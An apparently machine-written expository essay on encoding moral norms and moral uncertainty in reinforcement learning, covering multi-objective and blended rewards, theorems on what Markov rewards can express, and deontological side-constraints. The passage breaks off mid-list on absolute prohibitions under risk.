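# Encoding Moral Norms and Moral Uncertainty as Multiple Objectives for Artificial Agents

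## Rewards, norms and moral theories: what the reader needs to know

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is usually a single number that the agent receives after each action. Machine ethics, a smaller field, studies how artificial agents can behave acceptably towards people, and a growing share of its work uses reinforcement learning. An agent normally has a job to do, and moral requirements affect how it should do it. The designer can include those requirements in the reward or keep them separate. This choice is harder when the designer does not know which moral theory is correct and wants the agent to take several into account.

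### An agent with one reward

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which a robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning under Moral Uncertainty* that the robot could clean a room in countless unacceptable ways, such as by breaking a vase or harming a cat. Suppose a cat is asleep on the carpet between the robot and a patch of dirt.

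The state $s$ is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next: where the robot is, where the cat is, whether the patch is still dirty. In each state the robot takes an action $a$, such as moving one step or running the brush, and the world passes to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action (this is what "Markov" means). A reward function $R(s,a)$ gives a number for each action in each state. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action for every state. Its expected total reward is

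$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that chance might do while the robot follows $\pi$. The agent's aim is the policy with the highest $V^{\pi}$.

Suppose cleaning the patch earns a reward of 10 and every other action earns 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Driving straight ahead takes one move before cleaning, so that route is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. A detour around the cat takes two moves, so it is worth $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$. The robot drives straight ahead because that route has the higher value and its reward function has no term for the cat.

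### Several rewards at once

The obvious repair is a second reward. Keep the reward for cleaning as the task objective, meaning what the agent was built to do, and add an ethical objective, a separate reward that scores how well the behaviour meets a moral requirement. Here the ethical reward is −10 if the robot runs over the cat's tail, which happens half the time when it drives straight ahead. Each policy now earns a list of expected totals, one entry per objective. This list is its value vector:

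$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = (V_1^{\pi}, V_2^{\pi}, \dots, V_d^{\pi}).$$

With two or more entries, "best" stops being obvious. Pareto efficiency settles part of it. A policy is Pareto-efficient if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. To get any further, somebody has to decide how the objectives trade off. The simplest way is a blended reward, which adds the separate rewards with fixed weights $w_i$:

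$$R_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i R_i(s,a), \qquad V_{\mathbf{w}}^{\pi} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i V_i^{\pi}.$$

In the table the task has weight 1 and the ethical objective weight 0.2.

| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Blended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 9 | −5 | 8 |
| Two-move detour | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Stay in the dock | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Staying in the dock is not Pareto-efficient, because the detour is just as good for the cat and also cleans the carpet. The other two policies are both efficient, and the choice between them depends on the weight. The detour scores higher when $9 - 5w < 8.1$, that is, when the ethical weight $w$ is above 0.18.

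A blended reward is practical because it turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process, to which every standard algorithm applies (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024, *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*). Alternatively, a utility function can combine the entries of the value vector non-linearly, for instance by giving extra importance to the lowest entry. The agent must then apply that function to its accumulated totals rather than to each step's reward, which complicates learning. If nobody can settle the trade-off in advance, the agent can learn a set of policies for people to choose from later. Most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only for a handful of objectives, and most published work uses two to four, whereas an agent built around the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values would need ten.

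### Two different problems

The cat example shows the problem of making an agent respect an undisputed moral requirement while it does a task. A different problem arises when moral theories disagree about what the agent should do and the agent has to act anyway. The value vector can describe this problem too, with one entry for each theory's score instead of one for cleaning and one for the cat, but it is far from clear that the theories' scores are in the same units.

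Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, draws a similar but not identical distinction between the technical question of how to encode values in an agent and the normative question of which values to encode. Methods for moral disagreement are technical proposals for agents whose designers have not settled the normative question.

Two families of moral theory come up often. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one whose consequences include the most total well-being, with everyone's counting equally. Deontologists hold that duties require some acts and forbid others, and that a somewhat better outcome does not cancel a duty. Suppose breaking a promise to a friend would please a stranger slightly more than it would hurt the friend. A simple utilitarian would break the promise, while most deontologists would keep it. An agent that gives each theory some credence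 (a probability of being correct) still needs a rule for choosing one action based on those credences and the theories' verdicts.

The two families also tend to use different words. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, separate judgements of right and wrong (along with obligatory, forbidden and permitted) from judgements of good and bad, better and worse. Goodness comes in degrees and an outcome can be neutral, whereas rightness has no degrees and, on their account, every action is either right or wrong. This matters for reinforcement learning because a reward is a quantity, which naturally suits judgements of better and worse. A norm is a rule that makes an action obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and it has no degrees for a reward to measure.

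Knoks and Slavkovik use policies to define right action. Given a separate moral reward, an action is morally right if it belongs to a policy that maximises that reward. This works well in the cat example, where the detour and the dock tie for the highest moral reward, zero, so both are permissible and driving straight ahead is wrong. It works less well when an ethical reward is given for good deeds, because anything short of the most generous policy available would count as wrong, which is a much harsher morality than most people hold.

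### How ethics entered reinforcement learning

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) made an early and influential proposal in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*. They assumed that there is a single "true" ethical utility function, which the agent cannot see. They modelled this with a partially observable Markov decision process, in which part of the state is hidden and the agent has to infer it from what it observes. They were responding to Stuart Armstrong, who in 2015 had considered an agent that maximises a mixture of candidate utility functions, each weighted by its current probability of being the true one. Such an agent can foresee that new information will change the mixture, and may therefore avoid the information. If the true function is instead a hidden fact about the world, the agent's objective stays the same while its beliefs about that objective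 change, so it gains nothing by remaining ignorant.

Their first test was "cake or death", a problem they took from Armstrong. The agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to baking people cakes being ethical and 0.5 to killing people being ethical. It can bake a cake for one person, which is worth 1 if baking is ethical, or kill three people, which is worth 3 if killing is ethical. The wrong choice is worth 0. The agent can also ask a companion which of the two is ethical, without penalty. Asking first is the best policy because its expected value is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$, compared with $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ for baking without asking and $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ for killing without asking.

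This is only partly reassuring. Killing scores three times as high as baking only because one moral hypothesis assigns larger rewards, and if asking reduced the reward by more than half a point, the optimal agent would kill three people without asking. Abel and colleagues consider this sensitivity to the penalty a virtue, since such an agent would not run horrible experiments on people to find out whether those experiments are wrong. That is a reasonable point, but the protection depends entirely on the sizes of the rewards and the penalty. Knoks and Slavkovik add that the agent in this example has no goal besides acting morally, so the example doesn't show how an agent should combine a task with a moral requirement.

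The other test in the same paper does include a task. A robot must fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, without knowing whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. One reward function covers the object, the robot, the time taken and the penalty for asking. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask whenever there is a fire, but their figures support this only if the robot is already more than 62.5% sure that the owner prefers the object. The long, safe route is worth 5.7 whatever the owner prefers. Asking first is worth at most 6.0 if the owner prefers the object and 5.2 if the owner prefers the robot, an average of 5.6 at even odds.

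In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) wanted to spare designers from listing moral rules. They assumed that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever people are doing, and used records of it to correct the task reward. The correction penalises actions that the agent favours but people almost never take, and gives a bonus for actions that the agent neglects but people nearly always take. Its size depends on how far the agent's action probabilities diverge from the human ones, multiplied by a scale factor that the designer sets. The agent then maximises the task reward plus this correction, so the method uses a blended reward whose ethical part is learned.

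In Wu and Lin's first experiment, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid to fetch milk. Sixteen babies are in the way, five of them crying. Moving onto a crying baby's square comforts it, and moving onto a quiet baby's square hurts it. With shaping, the robot hurt fewer babies and comforted more of them, more even than the simulated humans it learned from. But the grid has 48,620 equally short routes to the milk, so shaping could improve the robot's behaviour by choosing among them, with little loss of task reward. A driving task in which the car has to pick up stranded elderly people is a harder test. There, the agent rescued more people with shaping but earned slightly less task reward. In all three experiments, the "human" data came from random walks that Wu and Lin had programmed to follow the ethical rules. The results therefore show that an agent can recover rules from clean data, but the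 experiments did not test whether ordinary human behaviour contains those rules.

In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) made the explicit case for keeping objectives separate. They observed that ethical, legal and safety frameworks all ask a decision-maker to weigh several factors that may conflict. They argued that maximising a single expected utility supports this poorly, and proposed vector utilities with a non-linear rule for selecting actions. *Reward is Enough*, by David Silver and three co-authors, later claimed that maximising reward is enough to explain all intelligence, natural and artificial. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied by disputing the assumption that such a reward can be a single number.

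By then the multi-objective approach was spreading. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed work published before 4 January 2024, starting from 605 search results. They give the number of papers left after filtering as 62 in one place and 48 in another, so percentages would be unreliable. They list thirteen papers under multi-objective reinforcement learning, fourteen under ordinary single-reward reinforcement learning, and seven under inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent infers a reward from demonstrations. Only three appear under constrained or safe reinforcement learning, which limits what the agent may do while it maximises its reward. They nonetheless identify "ethics as constraints" as a trend alongside the multi-objective one, and advise researchers to accept that both are useful and to work on how to represent ethics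 within them.

These counts mostly measure popularity. Vishwanath and colleagues also found that few teams shared test environments, and that most compared their ethical agent with a baseline without ethics. Direct comparisons between ways of representing ethics were rare.

### Three questions inside the word "cannot"

Advocates of separate objectives often say that a single reward cannot do what several can. In their 2024 overview, Vamplew and colleagues refer to behaviour that is "difficult or impossible to achieve using a scalar definition of reward", where a scalar is a single number. This claim can mean at least three things, and a proposal may support it in one sense but not in another.

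Do any fixed weights produce the behaviour? For the vacuum cleaner they do: every ethical weight above 0.18 sends it around the cat.

Weights that work in one environment may fail when the environment or the options change. If an armchair is moved so that the detour needs three moves, the detour is worth 7.29. With the weight of 0.2 from the table, driving straight ahead is still worth 8, so the robot goes back to running over the cat. A larger weight would fix this room, but it could also be too small if the detour were longer.

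The single number doesn't show which requirement the agent broke. With the same weight, a run that hits the cat scores $9 - 2 = 7$, close to the 7.29 for a slow, harmless run by the three-move detour. Knoks and Slavkovik make a similar criticism of a Pac-Man agent that Noothigattu and colleagues trained to leave ghosts uneaten. The rewards behind its "constrained" policy mix points for playing well with penalties for eating ghosts, and Knoks and Slavkovik argue that this leaves no principled basis for calling any of its behaviour moral or immoral. The agent may still spare every ghost, but when it eats one, its score doesn't measure the moral failure separately from the quality of the play.

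## What a weighted sum of rewards can and cannot express

Suitable weights were easy to find for the vacuum cleaner, but some policies don't come first under any weights, even though no other policy does better on every objective.

### Three plans for a care home

Suppose a robot in a care home has enough charge for ten jobs a day. Each job is either cleaning a room, which earns 1 on the task objective, or checking on a resident who may have fallen, which earns 1 on the ethical objective. The rooms and the residents are at opposite ends of the building, and crossing it uses as much charge as two jobs. The robot has three plans.

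| Plan | Task value | Ethical value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean all day | 10 | 0 |
| Split the day | 4 | 4 |
| Check all day | 0 | 10 |

All three plans are Pareto-efficient. Let the task have weight $w_T$ and the ethical objective weight $w_E$. Neither weight is negative, since a negative weight would reward the robot for doing badly, and at least one is above zero. Cleaning scores $10w_T$, splitting the day scores $4w_T + 4w_E$, and checking scores $10w_E$. For splitting the day to beat cleaning, $w_E$ must exceed $1.5\,w_T$, and for it to beat checking, $w_T$ must exceed $1.5\,w_E$. These conditions cannot both hold, so no choice of weights makes splitting the day the best plan. Equal weights favor it most, but even then, with both weights set to 1, it scores 8 and the other plans score 10.

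The split plan is an unsupported policy, meaning that no other single policy beats it on every objective, but no weighted sum ranks it first. On a graph with one objective on each axis, it lies below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), so one of those two endpoints always has a higher weighted sum.

This limit applies to weighted sums of these two rewards, but a purpose-built reward can avoid it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a method that works for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. The agent receives +1 whenever its action matches the policy and −1 whenever it doesn't. The designer could use this to reward the robot for following the split plan move by move, but would have to work out the plan first and write a new reward whenever somebody rearranged the building.

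### Tossing a coin

Suppose instead that the robot tosses a coin each morning, cleans all day on heads and checks all day on tails. Its average reward is (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. A defender of blended rewards can therefore say that the weights correctly rank the split plan last.

Weights don't make the coin toss the single best option either, though. With equal weights, cleaning, checking and tossing the coin all score 10, so the robot has no reason to prefer the balanced option. With any other weights, either cleaning or checking scores highest.

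The defence also works only if averages are all that matter. If the moral requirement is at least four checks every day, the split plan always meets it, but the coin toss breaks it on half of all days. A resident who falls on a cleaning day isn't helped by ten checks the next day.

Keeping two objectives doesn't solve this by itself. A designer could choose the policy whose lower entry is highest. If the designer applies this rule to the averages, the coin toss scores 5 and the split plan scores 4. If the designer applies it to each day's totals and then averages the results, the split plan scores 4 and the coin toss scores 0, because the coin toss leaves one objective at zero every day. If a requirement has to hold in every episode, the designer has to apply the rule within each episode.

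In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study a related problem, in which somebody prefers a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this caution with a curved utility function, under which each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate ask whether a designer could build the same curve into a reward. They prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, two rewards that rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions alike give totals that differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor, so a designer cannot add the curve and keep the same ranking. A suitable reward may still exist for a particular environment, where many sequences never occur. But the designer would need to know that environment in detail, and the reward would not produce the same behaviour in another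 one.

The care home is such an exception if the state includes the number of checks made so far that day. The reward could be 1 for each room cleaned, minus 10 if the day ends with fewer than four checks. Cleaning all day then scores $10 - 10 = 0$, checking all day scores 0, the coin toss averages 0 and the split plan scores 4. This is still a blended reward, because it adds the task reward to ten times a new ethical reward, which is −1 on days with too few checks. So whether any fixed weights work can depend on how the designer wrote the ethical objective.

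### When goals reduce to one reward

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some moment on, its distribution is always at least as good. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action, can represent the preferences if and only if they meet five conditions.

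| Condition | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of a third prospect never changes which is better. |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. |
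| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step. |

All but the last come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They are enough to give every history a utility $u$, and so to define a reward as the change in utility at each step, but that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Temporal γ-indifference removes the dependence. With it, a history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$ has the utility

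$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step. The discount $\gamma(t)$ may differ from step to step, which makes this slightly more general than the usual model with one fixed discount.

The rule of four checks a day is an example of what the temporal condition excludes. Suppose the robot can finish the day by either making three checks or cleaning three rooms. If it has already made one check, three more avoid the penalty, so checking scores 0 and cleaning scores $3 - 10 = -7$. If it has made none, the penalty applies either way, so checking scores −10 and cleaning scores −7. The earlier check reverses the preference, which multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot do. Adding the running count to what the agent observes fixes the problem. Bowling and colleagues recommend the same kind of fix for an agent that dislikes variance and so needs to remember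 its earlier winnings.

Lexicographic priority, where a lower objective counts only between options that tie on every higher one, breaks continuity. If the cat comes strictly first in the vacuum cleaner example, the detour (task 8.1, ethical 0) is better than the dock (0, 0), which is better than driving straight ahead (9, −5). Continuity requires a probability $p$ at which the dock is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the detour with probability $p$ and the straight route otherwise. The gamble's ethical value is $-5(1-p)$, which is negative for any $p$ below 1, so the dock is better. At $p = 1$ the gamble is just the detour, which is better than the dock, so no value of $p$ makes the two equally good. The other four conditions still hold, as long as the two objectives share a discount factor.

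Once the straight route scores below the dock, a blended reward always has a break-even probability here. With an ethical weight of 10, driving straight ahead is worth $9 - 50 = -41$, and the robot would leave the dock for any gamble with less than about a 16.5% chance of that route. A weight of 1,000 lowers this threshold to about 0.16%, and no finite weight lowers it to zero. Under both weights, the detour still ranks first among the three plain policies, as it does under strict priority. Ethical embedding relies on the fact that a weight can secure the right choice without reproducing the priority ordering.

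The theorem leaves open the moral question of whether violating continuity is a fault. A robot with strict priorities would stay in its dock for ever to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk to the cat's tail, which seems excessive. Refusing to trade is easier to defend when the harm is graver. The other conditions also have moral critics. Constrained optimisation usually limits average harm, which can violate independence. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a goal written as a reward cannot include values that share no common measure, or incomparable values, where neither option is better and the two are not equally good. As Bowling and colleagues acknowledge, completeness allows indifference between justice and mercy but not leaving them unranked.

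Bowling and colleagues also discuss Shuwa Miura's proof that multidimensional Markov rewards can express strictly more goals than one-dimensional ones. They add that each extra goal violates at least one of the five conditions, so a designer who wants such a goal has to say which condition it violates and why morality permits the violation.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider tasks that a designer might specify as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a partial ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they prove that no Markov reward can express some tasks in some environments. They assume finite environments, deterministic policies and a reward that ignores history.

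One of their counterexamples concerns an agent that must choose a different action in each of two states. Turn-taking is a moral version of it. Suppose the robot visits one resident in the morning and one in the afternoon, and fairness requires it to visit both Ann and Ben, in either order. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the rewards for visiting Ann and Ben in the morning, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ those for the afternoon. The fair plans earn $m_A + n_B$ and $m_B + n_A$, and the unfair ones earn $m_A + n_A$ and $m_B + n_B$. The two fair plans together earn the same total as the two unfair ones, so they cannot both earn more than both unfair plans. No choice of rewards avoids this unless the afternoon state records who had the morning visit.

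To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks are therefore more than contrived exceptions, although random sets of policies are not a sample of what people demand of robots. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports failure if none does.

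Skalse and Abate deal with multiple objectives directly. They assume a rule that ranks all policies, including random ones, by their value vectors. They prove that if any Markov reward reproduces the ranking in a given environment, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does so too. This makes the weakness of weighted sums much more serious, because a cleverer reward over the same states cannot rescue the ranking. They apply the theorem to four rules:

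- lexicographic priority
- maximising the lowest entry
- counting how many objectives reach their thresholds
- maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold

None of these reduces to a single Markov reward, apart from degenerate cases such as two objectives that rank all policies identically.

The recipe of giving +1 for each matching action doesn't contradict this, because it only ranks the right policy first, whereas Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking to be right. They defend the stricter standard because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of the other policies matters. The care home example supports their argument. A robot that follows the split plan but skips the last check breaks the requirement yet loses only a few points under the recipe, while one that makes all four checks in a different order may lose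 many. Still, in a small environment where the agent reliably finds the best policy, a reward that gets only the top of the ranking right could be good enough.

Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for what they call modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For any modal task in any one environment, some ordinary reward matches it, but no single ordinary reward matches it in every environment unless the task never really depended on what was possible. Their example of a modal task is an instruction always to be *able* to return to the start. Similarly, a care home might forbid the robot to park where a resident could not get out. The designer could penalise a list of forbidden parking places in one building, but the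 list would be wrong in the next, even though the requirement hadn't changed.

### Is reward enough?

The best-known dispute about single rewards began with *Reward is Enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Sutton and two others. Its thesis about intelligence concerns which abilities will develop in an agent that pursues a reward, whereas Sutton's earlier hypothesis, to which the theorems above apply, concerns which goals a reward can express. The theorems bear on some of the paper's premises but don't refute it, because an agent could become highly intelligent in pursuit of a reward that leaves out most of morality.

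Silver and his co-authors assume that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that it can represent weighted combinations, but answer that these miss unsupported policies and that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering. The claim about lexicographic orderings is true where values vary continuously, but a finite list of policies can be numbered from worst to best. On risk, the later theorem of Skalse and Abate counts against Silver and his co-authors if the reward has to be Markov and work across environments. Silver and his co-authors have a stronger case if the state can carry extra memory and the environment is known.

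Silver and his co-authors also argue that methods for several objectives solve special cases, and that a solution to the general problem covers those cases too. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the vector problem is the more general one, because a single reward is a vector of length one. They are right mathematically, but an agent can't use value vectors to decide what to do until somebody supplies a rule for ranking them, and supplying that rule is the hard part of the moral problem.

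The two sides disagree less about abilities than their titles suggest. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a single reward is enough for knowledge and learning, for imitation, and even for the development and use of language, though not for its full human complexity. They dispute this for abilities that involve trade-offs. In perception, for instance, an agent has to weigh the effort of gathering information against the harm of a mistake, and they see no reason to assume that this trade-off is linear or fixed. That is plausible, but a single reward that depends on the state can also make the trade-off vary. To show that a single reward fails, they would need a case in which the state lacks the necessary information or the preferences break one of the five conditions.

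Vamplew and colleagues also argue from animals. They say that evolution selects for reproductive fitness alone, but the animals it produces have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and avoidance of pain. Pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and they conclude that one signal could not combine the two. The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that animals have several drives, since a single reward could still make pain urgent in one state and hunger urgent in another. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a similar distinction between a goal that operates across generations and the many goals within one lifetime. It accepts the theorem of Bowling and colleagues but questions whether open-ended evolution is the kind of goal-directed behaviour that the reward hypothesis was meant to describe.

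Vamplew and colleagues' argument is stronger when preferences change. An agent that observes its rewards separately can learn policies for several possible trade-offs while it follows one of them. If its owner later cares more about checks and less about cleaning, the agent can switch policies almost at once. An agent that has only seen the blended total has no record of how its behaviour scored on each objective, and must learn again. This advantage exists even if every owner's preferences are a plain weighted sum, so it doesn't depend on unsupported policies or strict priorities.

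They also argue that a single reward would be undesirable for general-purpose AI even if it were sufficient, because it risks unsafe or unethical behaviour. This is a claim about good design, and someone could accept it while agreeing with everything in *Reward is Enough*. In their 2024 overview of the field, Vamplew and colleagues make a milder case against weighted sums, arguing that a linear sum may fail to capture the intended behaviour.

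### Finding the moral part of a learned reward

In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) provide a test of whether one can still tell from a single number which requirement the agent broke. They used the video game Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. A capsule makes the ghosts edible for a while, and eating one earns 200 points. They made sparing the ghosts the moral constraint, but gave the agent only examples of players who spared them.

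The researchers generated the examples with a program rather than collecting them from humans. They trained the program on the ordinary game with an extra penalty of 1,000 for each ghost eaten, then made 3% of its moves random to imitate human error. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from 100 of the resulting games. This reward gives one weight to each of four events. The last column of the table shows the weights rescaled to about the size of the game's own rewards, as the researchers did before training.

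| Event | Game's own reward | Learned weight | Rescaled, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +0.00284 | +3 |
| Winning | +500 | +0.05507 | +53 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | −0.97059 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −0.23434 | −225 |

An agent trained on the learned reward ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game and scored 1,268.52 points. The upper bound for a player who eats no ghosts is 1,370. An agent trained on the game's own reward averaged 1,675.86 points. The first agent therefore learned the constraint from examples and still played well.

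Two games with the rescaled rewards, ignoring discounting, illustrate the objection of Knoks and Slavkovik to mixing game points with moral penalties. A player who spares every ghost, eats all 97 dots and wins scores about +317. A player who spares every ghost, eats 40 dots and loses scores about −116. Both have behaved perfectly by the only moral rule in the game, and the gap of more than 400 points is entirely due to skill. (Knoks and Slavkovik print the weight for winning as 0.5507. The smaller figure in the 2018 preprint is probably the right one, since it makes the squares of the four weights add up to 1, as they do for the other set of weights in the preprint. Their argument doesn't depend on it.)

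In Pac-Man, we can find the moral part of the learned reward by looking at the weight for ghosts and counting the ghosts eaten, because we already know that dots are points and that sparing ghosts was the moral rule. The examples alone don't contain this information. They came from players who were trying to win and to spare the ghosts at the same time, and inverse reinforcement learning infers one reward for everything the players did. With less familiar behaviour, such as a nurse's round, nobody could be sure which learned weights reflected duty and which reflected efficiency.

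Noothigattu and colleagues also wanted transparency. They trained a constrained policy on the learned reward and a point-scoring policy on the game's own reward, then added a program that chooses between them at every step. The choice depends on a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much the learned reward counts. At moderate values, the program uses the constrained policy while any ghost is edible and the point-scoring policy otherwise. An observer can see which policy is in use at any moment, but this doesn't show whether a particular move was made to spare a ghost, because the constrained policy also plays for points.

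The experiment also resembles the care home example. The agent ate many ghosts with $\lambda$ at or below 0.215 and almost none with $\lambda$ above 0.22. One would expect such an abrupt jump if the policies in between were unsupported, but Noothigattu and colleagues did not test whether they were.

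## Moral requirements as side-constraints

In a blended reward, an agent's gains elsewhere can outweigh any penalty for a violation. Some philosophers deny that rights and duties can be traded off in this way. The best-known statement of their view is Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

### Limits and goals

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, explains Nozick's distinction with a case in which somebody else will kill two people unless you kill one innocent person. If the aim is to minimise violations of rights, you should kill the one. Nozick called this position a "utilitarianism of rights", because it replaces total happiness with the number of violations as the quantity to optimise. The alternative is to treat rights as side-constraints, which are moral limits on what an agent may do rather than goals it should promote. On that view you mustn't kill the one, even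 though more people will die if you refuse.

An ordinary penalty gives an agent a goal. An agent that receives −1 for each broken promise tries to break as few as possible, so it will break one to avoid breaking two. A lot of work labelled deontological has this form. Vishwanath and colleagues classify twelve papers as deontological, including some whose systems encode social norms and then optimise a utility function. Only two of the twelve are also in their list of constrained or safe reinforcement learning papers.

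### Rewriting the constraint as a value

Consequentialists, who hold that an act is right when its outcome is best, have a powerful reply to Nozick. They can "consequentialise" his view by changing what counts as a good outcome. Brown quotes James Dreier's recipe, which is to take whatever feature of an action the rival theory treats as morally important and build it into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, that consequence gets a negative weight that takes priority over all other considerations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the rewriting as successful if the new ranking of outcomes yields the same, or nearly the same, verdicts as the original theory in every possible world.

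A ranking by the total number of killings clearly fails this test. The ranking has to depend on who is choosing, so that from my standpoint a world where I kill one person is worse than a world where you kill two. It may also have to depend on when the choice is made. According to *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, if value can be relative to agents and times, an absolute ban on lying becomes roughly the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

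Reinforcement learning already accommodates half of this, because a reward function belongs to one agent and the designer can penalise that agent's own violations while ignoring everyone else's. A robot that could prevent two killings by killing one person would then score −1 for killing and 0 for refusing.

Relativity to time is harder to encode, because the expected total adds up rewards from every moment. Suppose that breaking one promise now saves the robot from breaking two promises $t$ steps later, with a penalty of 1 for each broken promise and a discount factor of 0.9. The penalty is 1 for breaking the promise now and $2 \times 0.9^t$ for keeping it. If the later promises are six steps away, the penalty for keeping this one is 1.06, so the robot breaks it. At seven steps, that penalty is 0.96, so the robot keeps its promise, as duty requires, but only because the later penalties are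 discounted.

Brown denies that every moral theory can be rewritten as a consequentialist one. He models a theory as a rule that says, for any agent and any finite set of possible outcomes, which outcomes the agent may choose. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of outcomes such that the permitted outcomes are always the highest-ranked ones in the set. This definition is broad, since it requires only that the ranking and the theory permit the same outcomes, not that acts are right *because* their outcomes are best. Brown proves that a theory is consequentialist in this sense if and only if it meets three conditions.

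| Condition | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | Two agents who face the same options have the same permitted options. |
| No moral dilemmas | Every choice includes at least one permitted option. |
| Dominance | If X is permitted and Y is wrong when both are available, Y is never permitted while X is available. |

Side-constraints violate agent neutrality. If I must choose between a world where only you violate a right and one where only I do, I must choose the world where you do, while you must choose the one where I do. Absolute prohibitions can create moral dilemmas if every option in a situation violates one of them. Theories that permit any option that is good enough violate dominance. Suppose an outcome is permitted if its total well-being is at least 80% of the highest available total. Among outcomes worth 100, 80 and 120, the 80 is wrong and the 100 is permitted. If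 an outcome worth 60 replaces the 120, the 80 becomes permitted, although the 100 is still available.

The obvious answer to the first failure is to rank outcomes separately for each agent. Brown replies that such a theory no longer has a single good for everyone to maximise. Nobody ever chooses between an outcome for me and an outcome for you, so any way of merging our two rankings fits the theory equally well. He accepts that agent-relative views are coherent but denies that they are consequentialist. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further and argues that even Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics resist being rewritten as forms of consequentialism.

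Brown's point about a single good matters little to an engineer, since a robot needs only its own ranking. Dilemmas matter more, because in a finite problem an agent that maximises a number always has at least one best action, and its choice looks the same whether that action involves no wrong or is the least bad of several wrongs. Counting violations separately would distinguish the two cases.

### Absolute prohibitions under risk

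An agent whose constraints can't be traded off against other objectives still needs to know what to do when an action might violate one. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, discuss a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. If he isn't, shooting him means intentionally killing an innocent person, which is absolutely forbidden under the absolutist theory they discuss.

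Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers the policies open to somebody who believes in such a prohibition:

- **Forbid any risk.** Almost every act has some chance of breaking a promise that one has forgotten making, so an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid almost everything.
- **Forbid only certain violations.** Almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition would hardly ever apply.
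- **Forbid risks above a threshold.** This is more sensible, but it leads to a paradox when risks add up.

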